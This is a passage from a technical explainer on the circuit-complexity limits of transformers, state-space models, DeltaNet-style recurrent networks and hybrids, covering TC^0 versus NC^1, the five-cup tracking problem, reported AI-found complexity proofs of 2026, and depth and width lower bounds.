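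Cryptography helps explain why progress is slow. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that many lower-bound proofs rely on a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. A program can check this property efficiently from a function's full table of values. Such a property for TC^0 would distinguish Naor and Reingold's pseudorandom functions, which TC^0 circuits can compute, from random ones. If those functions are secure enough, no such property exists, and a proof that TC^0 ≠ NC^1 has to work in some other way.

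### Small improvements that would be enough

The structure of the S5 word problem could turn a modest lower bound into a full separation. Suppose the problem had a TC^0 circuit of size n³. For a million moves, the direct circuit would have size $10^{18}$. Cutting the sequence into 10,000 blocks of 100 moves would instead require a circuit of size $100^3$ for each block, or $10^{10}$ in total. The 10,000 results form a shorter sequence, which two more rounds reduce to a single answer while adding little to the size. The total is still about $10^{10}$, or $n^{1.67}$, at three times the original depth.

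More generally, if the original circuit has size $n^k$ and depth d, blocks of $n^\delta$ moves give a size of about

$$n^{1-\delta} \cdot (n^{\delta})^k = n^{1+\delta(k-1)}$$

and a depth of about $d/\delta$. Smaller blocks bring the exponent as close to 1 as desired, while the depth stays constant. A lower bound that keeps the exponent away from 1 at every constant depth would therefore prove that no TC^0 circuit exists.

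Allender and Koucký used this kind of argument in 2010. *TC0 wires* gives the version for Boolean formula evaluation: TC^0 ≠ NC^1 if there is a single ε > 0, even one as small as 0.001, such that the problem needs $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ wires at every constant depth. The known bounds fall short because their exponents approach 1 as the depth grows.

Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that to separate TC^0 from NC^1, it is enough to prove that an NC^1-complete problem requires $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires at depth d, for every c > 1 and all sufficiently large d. The exponent may therefore approach 1 as depth grows, provided it does so slowly enough. The known lower bound for parity has this form, but with c fixed at about 2.41. At depth 10, that value gives an exponent of 1.00015, whereas c = 1.1 would give 1.39. Parity cannot supply the missing bounds, because it has circuits of the same form of size for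 some other constant c, so the proof has to use a property that makes an NC^1-complete problem harder than parity.

### A task with only a restricted lower bound

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies a task for which what is proved and what is expected differ in this way. Knowledge tracing estimates what a student has mastered. The paper's model arranges concepts in a tree, and a student masters a concept after mastering most of the concepts directly below it. If each concept has three below it, computing mastery of the top concept means taking the majority of each group of three, then majorities of those results, and so on up to the root.

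This recursive majority problem is in NC^1, because the tree has about log n levels. Nobody has proved that it is outside TC^0. Majority trees can represent every formula of logarithmic depth, because the majority of a, b and 0 is a AND b, and the majority of a, b and 1 is a OR b. The problem is therefore outside TC^0 if and only if TC^0 ≠ NC^1.

A related lower bound holds for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negated inputs or negative weights. In such a circuit, changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar use a theorem by Håstad and Goldmann about trees that alternate between requiring all prerequisites and requiring any one of them. The theorem shows that for every depth t, there is a small tree of depth t that a monotone threshold circuit of depth t − 1 needs exponential size to compute. Monotonicity fits the educational setting,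 where learning more should not reduce a student's readiness. It doesn't fit transformers, which use negative weights, and Håstad and Goldmann note that general threshold circuits can compute their functions at much smaller depth.

The experiments in the same paper cannot fill the gap in the proof. A four-layer transformer learned to predict the root of a majority tree from random leaves, and a second network was given only the fraction of leaves that were 1.

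| Levels in the tree | Leaves | Transformer accuracy | Accuracy from the fraction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% |

The transformer seems to have learned little more than to count the leaves. The TC^0 limit cannot explain this, because a tree with 27 leaves has only three levels, which could be computed in three layers. When training also rewarded correct answers for the intermediate concepts, accuracy became nearly perfect on trees with three and four levels. The results also show that a model can use a simple shortcut to guess the answers to random instances of an NC^1-complete problem fairly well. Completeness alone does not protect a problem from such shortcuts, but random self-reducibility protects the S5 word problem.

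### The complexity results of autumn 2026

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in October and November 2026, but nobody had proved TC^0 ≠ NC^1 by December 6. The result that sounds closest is VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Aaronson gives the lower bounds as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ gates in Anthropic's proof and $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$ in OpenAI's, where Ω hides a constant factor. Both grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$.

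Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not carry over to Boolean circuits. The corresponding Boolean statement would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth about $(\log n)^2$ cannot compute functions in #P, which would put the permanent outside even non-uniform TC^0. But algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, which can work with the individual bits of a number. Fortnow gives the example of testing whether a circuit computes anything other than zero. A randomized program can do this quickly for an algebraic circuit, but the similar problem for an AND-OR circuit of depth 2 is NP-complete.

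According to Aaronson, both proofs end in a diagonalization, which should let them avoid the obstacle that Razborov and Rudich identified. This is a technical reason for hope, but no one knows whether the proofs can be adapted to threshold circuits.

Another result does concern Boolean circuits. On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that multiplying n × n matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic steps. This bound has no Boolean counterpart yet, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). A day later, the computer scientist Or Zamir noticed that an intermediate step in the proof implies a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains duplicates. Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation the same day and checked it in Lean, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord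 op vraag uit de jaren* (2026).

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a lower bound for element distinctness on lists of $2^w$ words with 2w bits each. If the whole list has N bits, a circuit of two-input gates needs at least on the order of $N(\log N)^\eta$ gates, for some η > 0 that the proof does not determine. Since the 1970s, researchers had been unable to prove for such problems that the required number of gates grows faster than the input.

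Element distinctness is nevertheless in AC^0. A constant-depth circuit with about N² gates can compare every pair of words at once and check that each pair differs in at least one bit. The new bound limits size, not depth, so it doesn't exclude the problem from TC^0. Allender and Koucký's argument can't use this bound either, because it requires a problem complete for NC^1 and a bound with an exponent above 1.

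An earlier result shows that widely used assumptions can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Its strong form stated that no algorithm does substantially better than $2^n$ for every clause length. The Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted both in October with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

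Some theorems about transformers relied on the strong form. In 2023, for example, Alman and Song assumed it to show that no algorithm can approximate attention in much less than quadratic time when the entries of its matrices are large enough. Their proof can no longer rely on that assumption, although Fortnow stresses in his post that consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The TC^0 upper bound and the exclusions in the table above do not use either hypothesis. The new algorithm also does not provide the faster circuit analysis that would prove lower bounds for TC^0, because rewriting a circuit as a formula with short clauses adds a variable for each gate, and a polynomial-size circuit may have far more gates than inputs.

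Experts disagree about how much these results should change expectations. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. On December 3, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP and that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Because TC^0 lies inside P, a proof of P ≠ NP would show, without any unproven assumption, that satisfiability is outside TC^0. It would not show whether the five-cup game is outside TC^0, because TC^0 and NC^1 both lie inside P and could still be equal.

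## Which other architectures fall under the bound

A transformer's forward pass stays within TC^0 because it has a fixed number of layers and threshold circuits can compute each layer in constant depth. Some architectures that seem to process a prompt one token at a time also meet both conditions.

### State-space models

A state-space model stores a vector of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each token by a linear rule:

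$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

S4, an early model of this kind, uses the same matrix $A_t$ at every token, while the later Mamba computes $A_t$ from the current token. The time and memory needed for each new token don't grow with the length of the text, whereas attention has to compare the token with every earlier one. The update also resembles how a person follows the ball in a shell game.

Starting from a state of zero and substituting each state into the next gives

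$$h_3 = b_3 + A_3 b_2 + A_3 A_2 b_1$$

and in general

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big)\, b_j$$

The chain of updates is now a sum over positions. Threshold circuits can add the terms in constant depth, so the architecture falls under the bound if they can also compute the matrix products in constant depth. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that threshold circuits can do this for both S4 and Mamba.

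In S4, the product is a power of one fixed matrix, $A^{t-j}$, and uniform threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix in constant depth. In Mamba, the matrices vary with the token but are diagonal, so their product is a separate product of numbers for each diagonal entry, which TC^0 circuits can compute. The theorem assumes log precision and negligible rounding differences between the step-by-step update and the sum. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the limit to numbers with polynomially many bits.

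Neither argument works for arbitrary matrices that depend on the token. Such a matrix could carry out any rearrangement of the five cups, so a circuit that computes products of these matrices would solve the S5 word problem.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves another limit without relying on a conjecture. The task is to look up a value in one table, look up the result in a second table, and so on. To get through L + 3 tables, a state-space model with L layers needs a state that grows with the problem size N. Specifically, $d^2p$ must be at least on the order of $N/L^3$, where d is the state's dimension and p is the number of bits per value. The same task is easy with L + 4 layers.

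### Experiments on tracking rearrangements

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small models to track three systems with 60 possible states each. The first, A5, consists of the even rearrangements of five objects and is as hard to track as the full S5 problem. The second, A4 × Z5, combines the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that wraps around at 5. The order of the moves matters in both, but A4 × Z5 is solvable, so a constant-depth method exists for it. The third is addition modulo 60, where the order doesn't matter. Because all three have the same number of states, differences in difficulty come from the structure of the moves.

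Each move had its own token, and the models had to output the state after every move. The measure was the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90% of sequences entirely right at each length. A one-layer recurrent network reached this threshold at every length tested for all three systems, as did a one-layer modified S4 whose matrix could depend freely on the token. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences of A5 and A4 × Z5 got longer. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more.

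The results for A5 match the theory's prediction. But the TC^0 bound cannot explain why the same models also needed more layers for A4 × Z5. Either these architectures cannot express the constant-depth method, or the models don't learn it in training. Merrill and colleagues do not determine which.

### What a nonlinear update costs

A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every update, for example $h_t = \max(0, A h_{t-1} + B x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the state and $x_t$ is the vector for the current token. It therefore performs one serial step per token, and a single layer can simulate any finite automaton. Mamba applies nonlinear functions only between its layers, so the recurrence within each layer stays linear in the state.

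Linear updates are popular because they are easier to train in parallel. Two of them combine into one update of the same form:

$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

When a recurrent network's updates are linear, a computer can combine them in a tree, as two-input gates do for parity, and finish 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds. A nonlinear function between the updates generally prevents them from being combined into a short form, so the straightforward way to train a classical recurrent network on 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 sequential steps.

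In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed that this difficulty is probably unavoidable by proving that a one-layer nonlinear network with log precision can solve a problem complete for L. The input is a list of one-way links, sorted by starting point, with at most one link from each point. The problem is to decide whether the links lead from one given point to another. The network stores its current point and, as it reads the list, follows any link that starts there. Given the links 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, a network that starts at 1 moves to 3 and then to 5.

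The best known circuits of two-input gates for such problems have depth proportional to $(\log n)^2$. For prompts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. Linear recurrent networks avoid most of this extra depth. Every problem they can solve is in PNC^1, the class of problems that can be solved by checking whether the output of a logarithmic-depth circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Merrill and colleagues estimate that, at these prompt lengths, simulating such a circuit with two-input gates takes about three times the depth of an NC^1 circuit.

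One experiment tested the difference by training models on graphs with up to 100 points. Transformers, Mamba and two of the more powerful linear networks (DeltaNet and RWKV-7) did well at those sizes but lost accuracy on graphs with up to 300 points, where only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect.

### Parity with a negative multiplier

Between Mamba and a classical network lie linear models with less restricted matrices. The simplest change is to allow negative multipliers. Take a state that consists of one number, starting at 1. A 0 in the input multiplies it by +1 and a 1 multiplies it by −1:

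| Input bit | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| State | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The state is −1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. Mamba's original multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, a state with such a multiplier settles toward one value or grows steadily. At constant precision, it eventually stops changing, even though the parity changes with every 1.

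In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved a general version of this for matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it otherwise leaves unchanged, and for a diagonal matrix the eigenvalues are the multipliers. At constant precision, a linear recurrent network cannot compute parity if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are real and nonnegative, however many layers it has. Grazzi and colleagues widened the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] in Mamba and in DeltaNet, whose matrices aren't diagonal. They trained on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

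| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The change requires no extra computation. Mamba remains in TC^0 because the argument about diagonal matrices works for multipliers of either sign.

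Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values, such as a point that rotates by 120 degrees at each step. Real diagonal matrices cannot produce this cycle at constant precision, but complex multipliers can. *Mamba-3* (2026) reintroduces complex-valued updates for this purpose, after earlier work had dropped them because they didn't seem to help language modeling. But rotations in a plane have the same combined effect in any order, so they cannot represent swaps of several cups, where order matters.

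### Swaps as reflections

DeltaNet can represent a swap directly. Its matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$, where I is the identity matrix and the layer computes the unit vector k and the number β from the current token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give an example with two entries and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$\beta = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

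With β = 1, the matrix replaces both entries with their average, erasing the difference between them. With β = 2, it swaps them, which is a reflection with one eigenvalue of −1. The original DeltaNet kept β below 1, so doubling β raises that limit to 2.

For the five-cup game, the state can be five numbers, with a 1 at the ball's position and 0s elsewhere. To swap cups 1 and 2, the layer uses $k = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and β = 2, which turns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). One layer can therefore track the ball through any number of swaps. In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, one layer of the extended DeltaNet fully learned to track five objects when each token either swapped two objects or left everything in place. The original DeltaNet with five layers worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32. Mamba did poorly with either range.

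The task is harder if one token can stand for any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, because a rearrangement can take four swaps and DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token. None of the models got a whole sequence of 30 such tokens right. When four tokens described each rearrangement, a five-layer extended DeltaNet was accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) instead let the layer apply several reflections per token. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of up to 512. To track reliably beyond the training length, the models needed two reflections per token for three objects and four for five objects, as the theory predicts. Two were also enough for all rearrangements of four objects and for the even rearrangements of five, although counting swaps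 suggests three and four, respectively. These two systems have the same structure as the rotations of a cube and a dodecahedron, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions. In a model trained on four objects, the researchers found a head that had apparently learned to represent rearrangements as rotations, since its two β values were both close to 2 and its k vectors lay almost entirely in a three-dimensional space.

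Each additional reflection lengthens the recurrence and increases the running time proportionally. With unrestricted matrices, one layer would be enough for any finite automaton, but Siems and colleagues consider that training such matrices would take too much computation to be practical. Adding layers helped less than adding reflections. With one reflection per token, even a five-layer model did not learn to track four objects.

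This failure does not reflect a limit on what DeltaNet can express. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can simulate any finite automaton and even solve a PNC^1-complete problem. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RWKV-7, which adds a correction similar to DeltaNet's to a diagonal matrix. The PNC^1-complete problem is to multiply a long list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and determine whether the top-left entry of the result is positive. Three layers split the matrices into factors of the form the architecture allows, and the fourth multiplies the factors. In training, both architectures learned to multiply such lists and stayed accurate on longer ones, while transformers did poorly.

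Another design, the permutation-diagonal network, multiplies a diagonal matrix by one that reorders the state's entries. It can also track five cups, but Merrill, Jiang and colleagues showed that it stays within NC^1. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection to Mamba-3. The modified model tracked five objects better than ordinary Mamba-3 and beat DeltaProduct with four reflections on longer sequences of a shell game with irregular timing.

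### Position encodings

Products of reflections can also take a transformer out of TC^0. Many language models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys before comparing them, so that the score depends on the distance between two positions:

$$q_i^\top R^{\,i-j} k_j$$

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) use the same rotation R for every prompt. The product of the rotations between positions j and i is therefore $R^{i-j}$, which depends only on the distance, as in S4, and transformers with RoPE stay within TC^0. *PaTH Attention* (2025) replaces $R^{i-j}$ with a product of DeltaNet-style matrices, one for each token between positions j and i. A one-layer transformer with two PaTH heads and log precision can solve an NC^1-complete problem.

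In training, PaTH needed fewer layers than transformers with rotary encodings to track even permutations of five objects with more than 90% accuracy. It was also better at recalling the last bit written while ignoring distractors. With one layer and 98% distractors, its error rate was 0.0001%, compared with 40.3% for rotary encodings. This recall task is well within TC^0, so PaTH's better result doesn't come from exceeding the bound.

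The paper reports a modest slowdown compared with rotary encodings, measured only for small attention heads. The products can also become unstable in the 16-bit format BF16, because rounding can push an eigenvalue's magnitude above 1 and repeated multiplication then makes the numbers grow without limit. β therefore has to stay slightly below 2.

### Hybrids and what large models use

Linear recurrent networks have a fixed-size state that cannot store an arbitrarily long prompt, so these networks, unlike attention layers, cannot reliably retrieve whichever earlier item is needed later. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers to get the abilities of both.

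*Olmo Hybrid* describes a task that needs both attention and recurrence. A program defines a long list of bits and five variables that point to entries in the list, swaps the variables many times, and then asks for the bit that the first variable points to. A transformer cannot solve this at every length unless TC^0 = NC^1, and a recurrent network's state is too small to hold the list. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or it can look up all five bits first and then track how they are swapped.

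With polynomially many padding tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC^1. The proof uses Barrington's theorem. The attention layers write out the list of moves that corresponds to a circuit, and the recurrent layers carry them out. It is an open question whether hybrids can evaluate Boolean formulas without padding.

Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with a largely matching design and training setup. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers are Gated DeltaNet, a DeltaNet whose state also decays over time, with the extended eigenvalue range. Despite its additional expressive power, the hybrid trained slightly faster per token in early benchmarks. It also matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens.

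These gains are not clear evidence of better state tracking. On code, where tracking variables should matter most, the hybrid was 2.5 points behind after the main stage of training and 0.8 points ahead after the next. On MMLU Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, it was 6.5 points ahead at that later stage.

Several large models now have hybrid designs, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba and Kimi Linear from Moonshot. According to the *Olmo Hybrid* paper, all three use Gated DeltaNet without the negative eigenvalues. At constant precision, such recurrent layers alone cannot even compute parity. But the TC^0 theorem for S4 and Mamba doesn't cover these layers, because their transition matrices are neither fixed nor diagonal.

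### Experts, graphs and diffusion

Many large transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the feed-forward block with a set of blocks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The bound still holds because Merrill and Sabharwal's proof allows any function of a position's vector, including one that first chooses a block. Some routers cap the number of tokens per block, which makes the choice depend on other positions. Applying the cap requires only counting and sorting, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth.

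A graph neural network stores a vector for each node of a graph and updates the vectors in rounds. In each round, it sums the vectors of each node's neighbors and applies a fixed function to the sum and the node's own vector. With log precision, a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute each round, so a fixed number of rounds stays within TC^0. Information also travels only one edge per round, so after four rounds a node's vector cannot reflect anything more than four edges away.

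A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network many times, removing some of the noise each time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that extra runs don't let the model solve inherently serial problems, provided that the network has learned its denoising objective well and the output has a fixed number of dimensions. The objective determines what the network should output at each noise level, and under these conditions a constant number of runs comes close to the final distribution. More runs make the result more precise, but they don't extend the calculation the way extra loops do in a looped transformer. The theorem may not hold if the output grows with the problem, as it can in diffusion models that write text. However, the paper notes that experiments with language models so far don't suggest a strong benefit from additional serial steps.

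| Architecture | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encodings | Within TC^0 | The rotation depends only on distance |
| Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers | Within TC^0 | Routing needs at most counting and sorting |
| S4 | Within TC^0 | The products are powers of one matrix |
| Mamba | Within TC^0 | The products are separate products of numbers |
| Graph network, fixed number of rounds | Within TC^0 | Each round is a sum and a fixed function |
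| Diffusion model, fixed output dimension, well trained | Within TC^0 if its network is | A constant number of runs is enough |
| Permutation-diagonal network | Within NC^1; solves an NC^1-complete problem | Its matrices can rearrange the state |
| Transformer with PaTH attention | Solves an NC^1-complete problem | Its scores contain products of reflections |
| Hybrid of attention and extended Gated DeltaNet, with padding | Contains NC^1 | Attention writes out the moves and recurrence carries them out |
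| Extended DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Within PNC^1; solves a PNC^1-complete problem | Four layers can multiply arbitrary small matrices |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, log precision | Within L; solves an L-complete problem | One serial step per token, with a small state |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, polynomial precision | Within P; solves a P-complete problem | One serial step per token, with a large state |

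## What the bound says about a model of fixed size

The TC^0 bound applies as prompts grow without limit, but a real model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it accepts. Once input length has a maximum, a single lookup-table circuit of depth 3 can solve any yes-or-no problem, so strictly speaking the bound rules out nothing for a model with a window of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer that must fail on some inputs when length is unlimited may still succeed on every input that fits in its window.

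The objection is correct, but such a circuit may be far too large to build. Five cups allow 10 different swaps, so a lookup table for 100 swaps has $10^{100}$ rows. For a model of fixed size, it is useful to know how many layers and how much width a task needs at a given length. We cannot get these numbers from the TC^0 theorem, because the circuits in its proof have such large constants. Explicit constructions show how many layers are enough, and limits on how much information attention can carry show when a model has too few.

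### Combining moves in a tree

The five-cup game doesn't require one layer per swap. Neighboring moves can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, even before anyone knows where the ball is, as long as each result records where the contents of all five cups go. A five-digit code can do this. Its first digit is the final cup of a ball that starts under cup 1, its second digit is the final cup of a ball that starts under cup 2, and so on. Swapping cups 1 and 2 is then 21345. Take the swaps 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–5, 2–4, 1–3 and 3–5:

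| Round | Moves per result | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 52341, 14325, 32145, 12543 |
| 1 | 2 | 31245, 12534, 54321, 52143 |
| 2 | 4 | 51234, 34125 |
| 3 | 8 | 53412 |

A ball that starts under cup 1 therefore ends under cup 5. Eight moves take three rounds, and n moves take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. If each round takes two layers, one to fetch the neighboring result and one to combine the two results, a 100-layer model can run 50 rounds. That is enough for $2^{50}$ moves, about a quadrillion.

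This figure greatly overstates what to expect. A head would have to pick out one position among $2^{50}$, whose index takes 50 bits, while a BF16 number has only eight significant bits. Merrill and Sabharwal's explicit construction also needs more than two layers per round, because it has to fetch the partner's result, combine the two and clear out old values. It uses $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so a 100-layer model has room for 23 rounds, or about 8.4 million moves. If every round has to use the same weights, the construction takes 8 layers per round and 9 more at the end, so 100 layers are enough for only 2,048 moves.

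Training also may not find a construction that exists. In their test of seven theories, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were much more accurate than predictions of success, which often rest on handcrafted constructions. A language model also needs its layers for everything else it does with a text. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), earlier studies found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less than the first, and found no evidence that later layers combine partial results.

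The construction needs only 85 layers for a million moves, so the TC^0 bound does not rule out a 100-layer model that tracks five cups through every swap in a million-token prompt.

### What logarithmic depth can do

The tree works for any finite automaton, since each token maps the automaton's current state to its next state, and two such maps combine into one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose depth grows with log n can recognize every regular language, meaning every language a finite automaton recognizes. An automaton with s states has up to $s^s$ maps, so the tables that combine them get wider as the automaton gets larger, but not as the prompt gets longer.

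They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path joins two points of a graph, including graphs with one-way links. The prompt gives a table of which points link directly to which others, followed by $n^3$ padding tokens for a graph with n points. Each padding token stands for a start i, a midpoint k and an end j. In one layer, the token checks whether the model has already found paths from i to k and from k to j. In the next, the table entry for i and j checks whether any midpoint worked. Every two layers therefore double the length of the paths the model can detect.

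The total is $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for a graph with 128 points and 80 layers for one with 2.1 billion. The padding is a tighter limit, because a million-token window has room for the table and padding of a graph with at most 99 points. The construction also uses some heads that attend in both directions, which a decoder doesn't have.

### Width and generated tokens as substitutes for depth

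A wider network can combine more than two results per round, but the required size grows steeply. A plain lookup table for combining two rearrangements of five objects has 120² = 14,400 rows. Combining four at a time would halve the number of rounds but require 120⁴ rows, about 207 million.

A transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width stays within TC^0. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that, if TC^0 ≠ NC^1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups only if its width grows faster than any polynomial.

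Generating a few tokens before answering doesn't lift the limit either. If their number grows only with log n, the model stays within TC^0. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible sequences of $\log_2 n$ tokens is

$$V^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 V}$$

which is polynomial in n. A circuit can consider all these sequences at once. For each one, it checks in parallel whether every token is the one that the model would have generated after the tokens before it. Exactly one sequence passes, and the circuit outputs the model's answer for that sequence. A number of extra layers proportional to log n is enough for the five-cup game, but the same number of generated tokens is not, unless TC^0 = NC^1.

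Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth and width affect trained models. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, with lengths of up to 1,024. One series had 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the other had widths of 128 to 1,024 with 6 layers. For each size, they took the best model and recorded the last position at which it still tracked the state with at least 95% accuracy. Two formulas fitted the results closely:

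$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

Here d is the number of layers, w is the width and n is the number of moves that the model can track. The formulas give these values:

| Layers, at width 512 | Moves tracked | Width, with 6 layers | Moves tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Adding about five layers doubles the number of moves, while doubling the width adds only about seven moves. If the second formula held far beyond the tested range, a 6-layer model would need a width of about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to match the 24-layer model. But that formula is based on only four widths.

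At 24 layers, the estimate of two layers per round would give 4,096 moves, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction guarantees 16. The trained models therefore fall in between. They may do better than the construction on short sequences by combining more than two moves at a time.

### Attention as a limited message

Some limits on fixed-size models can be proved without relying on an unproven assumption. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves one for a single layer, using a problem about three people. Faye has a table of a function f, Grace has a table of a function g, and Xavier has a number x and must find f(g(x)). Both functions map the numbers from 1 to n to numbers in the same range. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message, but they cannot talk to each other.

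Faye doesn't know g(x), so she cannot tell which entry of her table Xavier needs. There are $n^n$ possible tables, and telling them all apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different tables lead to the same message, and Xavier will sometimes get the wrong answer.

In a transformer, f and g are tables in the prompt and x is the last token. Attention sums the contributions of Faye's tokens before they reach the last position, so each head delivers only d numbers and a total weight, however long the table is. With H heads and p bits per number, the message has H(d + 1)p bits, and the layer fails if this is less than $n \log_2 n$. A layer as wide as GPT-3's, with 96 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, can deliver 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to it only when each table has more than about 14,000 entries.

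A second layer changes the problem, because Grace's tokens can now collect information from Faye's before Xavier reads them. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a way to handle any fixed number of layers. Their task for two layers works like this example. A prompt lists the head of every department in every year, then the department of every employee, then one employee's name and finally a year. The model has to name the person who headed that employee's department in that year. Three layers are enough:

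1. The token with the employee's name looks up the department.
2. The last token, which contains the year, reads the department from the name token.
3. The last token looks up the head of that department in that year.

With two layers, the department reaches the last token too late to be used in a lookup. The last token could instead use the first layer to collect the heads of all departments for its year, then select the right one once the department arrives. This requires enough width to store a name for every department. Alternatively, each entry in the employee table could collect the heads of its department for all years, which requires enough width to store a name for every year. Neither method works if the numbers of departments and years are both too large for the model's width. Chen and colleagues proved that no other method works in that case either.

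The general task chains L tables, and each step after the first uses a new part of the final token, as the example uses the year. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, with the largest first. Chen and colleagues model each table as a player and each layer as a round of messages. Each player can receive messages from all players earlier in the prompt, but each message is limited to about 2Hdp bits per token the receiver holds. Players receive nothing from later players, because decoder tokens cannot attend to later positions.

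The proof tracks a large set of possible tables that all lead to the same messages. In each round, it fixes the messages to the values consistent with the most tables. A message of B bits has $2^B$ possible values, so some value is consistent with at least $1/2^B$ of the tables. After L rounds, the set still contains two versions of the first table that differ in an entry the question can ask about. The last token has received the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

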